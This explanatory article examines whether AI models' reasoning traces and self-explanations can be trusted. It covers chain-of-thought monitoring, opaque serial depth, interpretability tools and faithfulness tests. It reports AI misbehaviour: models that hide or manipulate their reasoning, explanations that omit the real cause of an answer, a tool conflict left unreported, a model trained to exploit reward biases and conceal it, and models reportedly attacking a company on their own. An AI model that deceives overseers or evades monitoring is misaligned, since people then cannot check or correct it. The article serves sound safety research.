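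Reasoning traces seemed to offer a way around this problem, because people could read a model's working in English instead of trying to interpret billions of numbers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere called these traces a unique opportunity for safety, since an overseer could check them for an intention to misbehave. They added that such checks will miss some misbehavior.

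The design of chat models gives one reason to hope that their written reasoning can help explain their answers. Nearly all are transformers, in which information passes up through the layers and can return from the top to the bottom only as a token the model has written. A single pass can perform a huge number of computations in parallel, but only a limited number of steps that each depend on the last. If a task needs a longer chain of steps, the model has to write some of them down. Because the model learned its words from human writing, the words in its written reasoning should mean roughly what they mean to people.

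The other reason is that, in training, OpenAI tries to reward only the outcome of the reasoning and to leave the trace alone. A model that never loses reward for an incriminating thought has no direct incentive to hide one. Pachocki says this is the main reason OpenAI has hidden ChatGPT's traces since o1-preview, its first reasoning model. If users could see the traces, OpenAI would come under pressure to train them to look polite and safe. OpenAI also wanted to stop competitors from training their models on the traces, which Pachocki calls a secondary reason.

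This puts the interests of users and overseers in conflict. OpenAI shows users a summary so that the original stays candid, and only the company and the testers it admits can read the original. The policy may well be the right one for catching dangerous behavior, but the parent can read only the summary.

The original reasoning is also becoming less dependable. Pachocki gives three causes. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Second, models have got better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, they can do much more without writing any reasoning.

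The last of these matters most for everyday questions. To work out a dose, a model might convert pounds to kilograms, multiply by the dose per kilogram and divide by the strength of the syrup. It may easily be able to do these three steps in the computation behind a single token, so it need not write them down. The argument that hard reasoning must appear in the trace is strongest for long, difficult tasks and barely applies to a question like the parent's.

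### Recurrent depth and opaque serial depth

A change in design could let models do longer chains of reasoning without writing them down. A looped transformer passes its internal numbers, which no person can read, through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Engineers call this recurrent depth. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small downloadable model that runs through its 22 blocks of layers twice. Each token therefore gets 44 blocks' worth of computation from 22 blocks' worth of parameters. Another model, Ouro, runs through 48 blocks four times, for 192 blocks' worth of computation per token.

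*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much reasoning a design could hide in this way by breaking the computation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before it. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because two pairs can be added at the same time, followed by their sums. Adding eight has a depth of 3.

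The same calculation works for a whole network, such as one with a single input, two layers of four neurons and a single output. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a parameter and applies a simple cutoff function, which takes 2 operations. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by parameters at the same time (1 operation), adds the products (2) and applies the cutoff (1), for a total of 4. The output multiplies and adds but has no cutoff, so it takes 3. The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

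There are many ways to break a computation *f* into operations, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the shallowest:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \in C}\; \text{Length}(P)$$

Here *C* is any circuit, or arrangement of simple operations, that computes *f*, and *P* is a path through it. The circuit's size must be reasonable, because otherwise a giant table of answers to every possible input would count as a shallow way to compute almost anything. *Opaque* serial depth is the greatest depth between consecutive points that people can interpret. In an ordinary chat model those points are the tokens, so a reasoning trace of ten thousand tokens adds almost nothing to the opaque serial depth.

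The opaque serial depth of Gemma 3 27B, a downloadable Google model, is at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length the bound is 11,662, and doubling the length of a text raises it by only 20. The depth counts elementary operations, so 11,662 of them amount to far fewer steps of reasoning in the everyday sense.

Other designs behave very differently. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* is the length of the lists of numbers, and *R* is the number of reasoning steps.

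| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Network that carries a hidden state from token to token | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
| Transformer that reasons in lists of numbers instead of words | *L* × *R* (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Any of these with a lasting memory that people can't read | No limit |

If a model the size of Gemma 3 27B did a thousand steps of reasoning in numbers instead of words, the bound would rise from about 11,700 to more than 11 million. Looping would raise it much less. Running the whole network twice would roughly double the bound, to about 23,000.

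Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that opaque serial depth has limits. It depends on a judgment about which points count as interpretable, and there is no precise definition of that term. A trace made of readable words counts even if the words mislead. The measure therefore shows how much reasoning a model could leave unwritten, but not how much it actually left out of a given answer.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

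Looped transformers became a public controversy in September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported, shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in the model. Kahn (2026) collected the reactions in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the step "potentially reckless". He pointed out that in July, after several OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face on their own, investigators worked out what had happened partly by reading the models' traces.

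Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current top models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that traces are becoming a less reliable guide but said the reasons don't depend on changes in architecture.

If Raschka's figure is right, it rebuts the most alarming version of the claim that looping threatens oversight. A 32-layer network that runs twice is about as deep as a 64-layer network that runs once, and nobody had called the latter a threat to oversight. A looped model can also still write a full reasoning trace. Raschka thinks that looping does little to make traces less legible, and that stronger models may write shorter traces because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, and that few people conclude Sol is much harder to understand.

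The critics' better argument is about future development. According to Kahn, several of them worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, observed that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now and could easily turn up. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes and shares this objection, though it finds Pachocki's figure reassuring about Astra as released.

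It is uncertain whether anyone would want to use more rounds. Nanbeige's developers found that going beyond two brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. But Raschka also describes an experimental model that kept improving at mathematics and programming beyond two rounds.

A second doubt is whether depth is the right thing to measure. A forum post, *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, reports tests of how long a chain of steps models can complete without writing anything down. Astra managed chains about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model and seven times as long as GPT-4. A twofold difference in depth would suggest a smaller gap. The author later found that Astra could guess the result on some of the simpler tests using statistical shortcuts, which may explain part of the gap. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, asked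 specialists in circuit theory about the general argument, and they told him that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low.

OpenAI's own tests found that Astra's traces reveal less about its behavior than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. They also found that Astra has more control over what its traces contain. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture did not cause this, but Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* calls the cause of the overall decline unclear and says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

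Outsiders can't settle the matter because of secrecy, the plainest of Burrell's three reasons. OpenAI hasn't published the architecture of Astra or GPT-4, so "within a factor of two" can't be converted into a number. Even after the release, Raschka had to treat the use of looping as a likely rumor. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that companies should regularly report the opaque serial depth of their most advanced models, including those they use only internally, and have outside experts verify the figures. A company could do this without revealing the full design, perhaps by giving the depth as a multiple of a downloadable model's depth.

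Little of this changes what a ChatGPT user sees, since OpenAI already hid most of the trace. It could instead hurt the company's researchers and the outside testers who read the original traces. If they can learn less from the traces, they will need to look for an answer's causes in the model's activations.

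## Finding the causes of an answer inside the network

One way to look for an answer's causes is to remove or change part of the input, run the model again and check whether the answer changes. Researchers call removing part of the input "input ablation". If the parent deletes her child's weight from the question and the dose changes, the weight was one of the dose's causes. This method doesn't use the model's activations, but others read them to find out what happened between the question and the answer.

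### Changing the question

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of experiment. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behavior, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and counts how often the behavior still occurs. One investigation costs a dollar or two.

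In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, because it picks a number from 0 to 9 and adds 2. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies, for example by giving it as 2 to 9. When the investigating model renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. The names upper and lower also triggered the error, but multiplier and offset did not. Gemma had apparently relied on what the names suggested instead of doing the arithmetic. A programmer could use this explanation to predict when Gemma is likely to be wrong.

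The 30 repetitions matter because the software draws each reply at random. Suppose an edit cuts an error from 50% of replies to 20%. A user who tries each version once has a 40% chance of seeing the error disappear (0.5 × 0.8), a 50% chance of seeing no difference, and a 10% chance of seeing the error only after the edit, which would mislead her about the edit's effect.

These experiments link an answer to its input, but they don't reveal the computation in between or the training that made Gemma so sensitive to names. They can also miss a cause when another would produce the same answer, as when a label states a dose that the model also remembers from training. Some behavior has no cause that anyone can state. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a story whose main character changes from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording, and they filtered such cases out of their tests.

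### Sparse autoencoders

Activations are hard to read because of superposition, in which each neuron helps to represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much simpler network that researchers train to untangle them. It takes the list of numbers at one position in one layer and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, which it learns during training. Each entry is a feature, meaning a fixed pattern across the neurons that can be present more or less strongly. Training minimizes

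$$\Big\|h-\sum_i f_i d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

where *h* is the original list, *d*ᵢ is the pattern for feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ is that feature's strength, which can't be negative. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original list and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features, and λ sets how much it counts.

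The earlier toy network, with two neurons and three concepts, shows why the penalty is needed. When a text mentions ibuprofen and body weight, the neurons' values are 0.5 and 0.87. At least two combinations of features reproduce these values exactly.

| Ibuprofen | Body weight | Rental contracts | Rebuilt values | Total strength | Penalty at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.87 | 2 | 0.2 |
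| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.87 | 5 | 0.5 |

The reconstruction error is zero in both rows, so only the penalty distinguishes them. It is lower for the top row, which is the correct reading, since the text doesn't mention rental contracts. But the penalty also makes the autoencoder drop faint concepts. If ibuprofen were present at a strength of only 0.04, leaving it out would add 0.0016 to the error, while including it would add 0.004 to the penalty.

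The autoencoder learns its features without a list of concepts to look for, so the features have no names. A person or another model reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and writes a label for what those texts have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the training never rewards features for being readable. They add that a label can correctly predict when a feature is active and still describe something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to. For instance, a feature labeled "ibuprofen" might respond to dosing charts.

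For a single answer, a sparse autoencoder lists the concepts active at each position. The list doesn't show which of them the answer depended on. Researchers can test one of these features by suppressing it and watching the output, but a large model has millions of features, so they need a way to choose which to test.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs narrow the search for causes by estimating how features affect one another and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight model at the time.

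The researchers first trained a replacement model with 30 million features to imitate the part of each layer that transforms the numbers at each position separately. For a given prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns and added "error nodes" for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce. They then calculated how strongly each feature raised or lowered later features and, finally, the score of one output token. They removed minor influences and grouped related features by hand, which left a diagram of the main steps.

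The diagram is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it on that model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered "Austin", and the diagram contained a step for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld treat such interventions as the best available standard for this kind of explanation, because a wrong explanation can fail the test. The test isn't fully independent, since the features still come from the replacement model.

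In the best-known example, Haiku added 36 and 59 using two paths at once. One used features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave an estimate near 92. The other used a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gave a last digit of 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it replied that it had "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1" and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the graph contained no such procedure. A graph for the longer conversation showed the same features as before, so asking for an explanation had not changed the method. Haiku's answer was right and its explanation was plausible, but the explanation was not faithful to the method it used. Lindsey and colleagues think this mismatch arises because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating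 explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic separately.

A graph of a wrong answer is more useful for deciding when to trust a model. In Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked what sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball, but it declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

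The same mechanism probably explains an error Haiku made. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. The familiar-name features were active, although the model evidently lacked the answer. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. If this holds more widely, users have reason to be especially careful with obscure facts about well-known people. The researchers suspect they have found only part of the mechanism, since some of their interventions had to be very strong to have an effect.

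Lindsey and colleagues found these graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model computes. Each covers a single output token, and the method doesn't explain why the model attended to one part of the text rather than another. A trained researcher can often spot the key steps within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, but testing that understanding can take longer. A parent waiting to give a child medicine couldn't do this in time, even with the training.

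### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, a method that turns a model's activations into English. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations from one position in the text as a list of numbers and writes a few short passages describing it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the list from those passages alone.

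Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the two together. The verbalizer earns more reward the closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, and the reconstructor learns from the same comparison. Their score, the fraction of variance explained, is

$$1-\frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean}}$$

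If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not require readable English, and untrained verbalizers produced nonsense. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to imitate those guesses before rewarding it for reconstruction, and later penalized it for straying too far from that style.

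The method helped explain a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation that led to a Russian reply, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the reply's language long before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

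This suggested that the model was looking for clues to the user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not, and later found such examples in the training data. That is good independent support for the explanation, but they may not have needed the autoencoder to find it. Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone, though the people who wrote the description already knew the answer.

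Another case is closer to the parent's problem of a dose that supposedly comes from a label. A user gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and then relied on that number instead of the tool's result, and an attribution graph supported this.

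Anthropic also tested whether the method could reveal a hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes that didn't call for it. An AI auditor had to find the single motive behind the odd behavior. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with the new method but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while auditors without the method succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

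This is a large relative improvement, but even the better auditors failed at least 85% of the time. The autoencoder also helped auditors who could search all of the model's training data. They mostly searched the post-training data, which didn't contain the Oxford study. The autoencoder gave no advantage to auditors who could search only the pretraining text, where they often found the study almost immediately. The method therefore seems most useful when the incriminating training data is missing or hard to find.

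Anthropic acknowledges that the descriptions contain invented details. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as a quotation from a text, but the phrase was not in that text. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each position it describes. Describing every position in a 200-token answer would produce about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. For long transcripts, researchers have to choose which positions to read.

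### Does a good reconstruction mean a true explanation?

A high reconstruction score shows that a description carries a lot of information about the activation, but the description can still be false. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description claiming that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The words may be all the reconstructor needs to identify the state. If so, the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score.

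*How robust are natural language autoencoders* directly tests this possibility. The experimenters trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small downloadable model. The first started with Claude's normal guesses about the text, and the second with guesses Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the first scored 0.70 and the second 0.68, although 99.3% of the second's claims were implausible. A likely reason is that even the false guesses usually quoted the last word correctly, and that word may carry much of the information the reconstructor uses.

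Training removes some kinds of falsehood. In another experiment, Claude's guesses all ended with the Roman senator Cato's demand to destroy Carthage. The verbalizer learned to repeat this sentence, then dropped it early in the reconstruction training, probably because it took up space without helping with reconstruction. This training tends to remove useless text, but a false statement can survive if it helps the reconstructor.

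The problem also affects normally trained autoencoders. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four that Anthropic had released for downloadable models. For each one, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in its descriptions. Yet a separate model that read only the descriptions picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. A description can thus convey the right subject and direction while getting most of its details wrong.

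Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced individual claims with false alternatives and ran the reconstructor again. The score changed noticeably for only about 2% of the specific claims. Dingeto treats this as a lower bound, because the test can miss claims that matter. Paraphrasing the descriptions hardly hurt the reconstruction, but masking the words that carry their content ruined it, which again suggests that the score depends mainly on the gist.

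Anthropic's larger autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is more accurate. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, its claims about a text's theme are plausible 64% of the time, and its claims about specific details 24% of the time. Yet its reconstruction score is 0.61, lower than the score of the small autoencoder trained on falsehoods. This is another sign that a higher score doesn't mean more accurate text, although comparing scores across different models is risky.

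These checks all test claims about the input, which a reader can compare with the original text. Explaining an answer requires claims about what the model did with that input, and those are much harder to verify. The best evidence for them comes from interventions. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse instead, used the reconstructor to convert both versions into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, so the description had at least partly captured something that influenced the output.

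Two other tests are less encouraging. Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, asked two downloadable models survey questions with and without pressure, such as a claim that most people had chosen a particular option. Sood then trained a simple classifier to extract three facts from the autoencoders' descriptions of the models' activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.992 for which answer the model gave and 0.814 for which option the pressure favored, but only 0.601 for whether the pressure had changed the answer. A classifier that read the activations directly did better, so the descriptions left out some of the evidence in the activations. Scores were higher on a set of questions about users' stated opinions, but that set contained only 32 distinct claims.

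Karvonen and colleagues tested whether these tools help predict the effect of changing the prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the model's behavior. It did no better with access to a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an "activation oracle", a model trained to answer questions about activations. The natural language descriptions often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but they described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

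This seems to conflict with the success in the hidden-motive test, but Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A motive that researchers planted through special training shows up as something out of place, such as a reference to scoring biases in a conversation about soup. But the cause of an ordinary answer, the kind people most often want explained, is usually somewhere in the prompt, among many other things that the descriptions also mention.

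Anthropic recommends reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming any finding by other methods. Researchers could search the training data to check findings about the foreign-language replies, but confirmation is harder when nobody can observe the truth. For example, the descriptions suggested that Claude recognized it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. If that is right, test results may be a poorer guide to everyday behavior. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the activations could represent something simpler, such as the artificial style of the prompts.

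### Who can use these tools

So far, developers and researchers have benefited most. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, and could follow up suspicions by searching its own training data. Outside researchers can use its published code and the trained autoencoders for several downloadable models. Anyone can read descriptions of such models' activations in a demonstration on the website Neuronpedia.

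The parent can't learn from the demonstration why Claude gave her a particular dose. She would need the activations from her own conversation and an autoencoder trained for the model she used, and she can't get either from Anthropic's published tools. She could get activations by running a downloadable model, but they would explain that model's answer, not Claude's.

She can still change the question, asking in several new conversations for the dose with the child's real weight and then with half that weight. If the dose stays the same every time, the model is probably ignoring the weight, and she should call a pharmacist. If the dose changes, the weight affects the model's answer, but the dose could still be wrong.

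## Whether a model's explanations of itself are true

Editing the question and asking again takes the parent several conversations. It is much easier to ask Claude why it gave that dose, but she can't tell by reading the answer whether it is true. Researchers call this kind of answer a self-explanation.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

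Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59 was plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but seem implausible. If Gemma 3 27B had explained its mistake about the randomNum function by saying that the parameters were called max and min, a programmer might have found this implausible, since the names have no effect on the arithmetic. But the explanation would have been largely faithful, because the error almost vanished when Karvonen and colleagues renamed the parameters.

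Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers shouldn't test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation seems right, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They think a convincing but false explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on one to interpret a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend.

They also warn that an explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words that led to its answer, but actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

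So a false explanation can, in principle, support appropriate reliance. But these users benefit from a pattern they don't know about, and they would have no warning if the pattern stopped holding. A faithful explanation gives the user something to check, such as the weight the model assumed for the child.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies the process it describes. They call for measuring how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and questions.

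### The hint test

Researchers rarely know what caused a model's answer, so it is hard to check whether the model's explanation is true. In the hint test, they introduce a cause themselves by adding a hint to the prompt.

1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, and the model answers A.
2. The researcher asks again and adds a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. If the model now answers B, the cue probably caused the change.
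4. The researcher reads the explanation for B. If it never mentions the professor, it counts as unfaithful.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) popularized a test of whether a model's explanation mentions what influenced its answer. In one version, the researchers gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, and their explanations justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models that write reasoning traces. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint in the prompt, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1.

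*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning trace with the answer that follows it in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint influenced one of 12 downloadable models.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.3% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read the traces would have missed the hint in about 12% of cases, compared with 67% for someone who read only the answers. Most users of chat products see only the answer, or at most a summary of the trace with it. A short answer leaves out many things, so an omission isn't always a false account of the causes. But the reader still doesn't learn that the model was following a hint.

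According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), tests of faithfulness often treat a single run as conclusive, although a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model chooses A in 70% of attempts and B in 30%, whether or not the hint is there. If the researcher asks once without the hint and once with it, the answer will change from A to B by chance in 21% of trials (0.7 × 0.3). In those trials, the model would be right to leave the hint out of its explanation, but the test would count the explanation as unfaithful. Repeating each question many times solves this problem but costs more.

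A more serious problem is that the newest models stopped following the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In a summary of their work, Mayne and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4 began to reliably ignore the hints and that Anthropic retired the measure with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They quote that model's system card, in which Anthropic admits that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

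If hints change a model's answers to 350 questions out of 1,000, researchers have 350 explanations to check. Five changed answers would be too few to estimate how often the model's explanations are faithful. Ignoring the hints makes the model more reliable but doesn't show that its explanations have become truer.

The test still works on some downloadable models. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) found that one set of hints changed 35% of the answers OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave to questions from a broad knowledge test.

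### Predicting the model's next answer

Another test, called counterfactual simulatability, checks whether an explanation helps someone predict how the model will answer related questions. It doesn't require tricking the model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader who believes this explanation will expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If the model says they can't, it wasn't using the rule it gave.

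If the model does say that penguins can fly, its explanation passes the test even though it is false about birds. The explanation is useful to anyone who knows that penguins can't fly, because it reveals the mistaken rule behind the model's correct answer about eagles.

A predictor may also guess the model's answers correctly without the explanation. For example, most people know that penguins can't fly and would expect a good model to know it too. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore describes a test with two phases. In the first, the predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the new question, and predicts the model's next answer. In the second, the predictor also sees the explanation and predicts again, and the explanation gets credit only for the improvement.

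Mayne and colleagues turn the improvement into a score called Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *A* is the share of correct predictions, with or without the explanations. The denominator is the largest improvement possible. A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

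For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so the NSG is 34.7%. In 1,000 predictions, errors would fall from 275 to about 180.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from 2025 on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets about health, business and ethics. Each question had two possible answers. A typical question described a patient's age, chest pain and test results and asked whether he had heart disease. In most datasets, the second question in each pair came from a real record that differed from the first in at most two details. Five models, including four of the 18, acted as predictors.

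Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table lists five models from across this range. Its last column gives the share of explanations that were "highly misleading", meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong prediction.

| Model explained | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
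| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models had the least helpful explanations, but beyond a modest size, bigger models were not clearly better. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored highest. The overall conclusion was the same for reasoning traces as for the explanations written for users.

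One of the misleading explanations came from GPT-5.2. It had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The explanation never mentioned gender, so a reader who believed it would have wrongly predicted that the model would continue straight again.

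Ethical dilemmas like this one had the lowest average score of the seven datasets, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. On the dilemmas, some small models' explanations made predictions significantly worse. Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models generally hid social bias. When models judged whether someone had a high income, for instance, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changes in race or sex did not. The models seemed to have trouble describing how they used the details most relevant to the task.

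Randomness accounts for only some of the failures. Nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers inconsistently, so Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this by asking two models the same questions many times. A predictor that always chose the most likely answer would have scored 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations actually scored about 35% for both.

### What better predictions prove

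Mayne and colleagues interpret their results as evidence for faithfulness. They argue that if an explanation helps an observer predict a model's decisions, it must contain information about how the model decides. This is a reasonable inference about explanations on average, but predictions can also improve for other reasons.

An explanation might help simply by making the original answer seem unlikely to change. When the model's answer stayed the same, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly expected a change 35% of the time without an explanation and 18% of the time with one. Any confident defense of the original answer, true or false, might have had a similar effect.

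Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models, choosing a model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than the replacements in all five families. The advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't write reasoning traces, so the traces can't fully explain it. Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

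But explanations written by other models, which had no access to the computation they were explaining, did nearly as well. For GPT-5 models, they scored 31.7%, compared with 35.9% for the models' own explanations, and in every family they provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of the models' own. Some of these explanations may still have been accurate, since models trained on similar text may decide in similar ways. Even so, most of the measured benefit did not depend on a model's knowledge of itself.

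An explanation can also be wrong about what caused a model's answers and still help people predict them. Suppose a model bases a dose on a child's weight but gives the child's age as the reason. Older children are usually heavier, so a parent who believed the explanation would correctly predict most of the model's answers. Her prediction would be wrong for a child who is unusually small for their age, which is when a mistake about the dose would matter most. Testers could expose the false explanation by changing only the age, but not by raising age and weight together.

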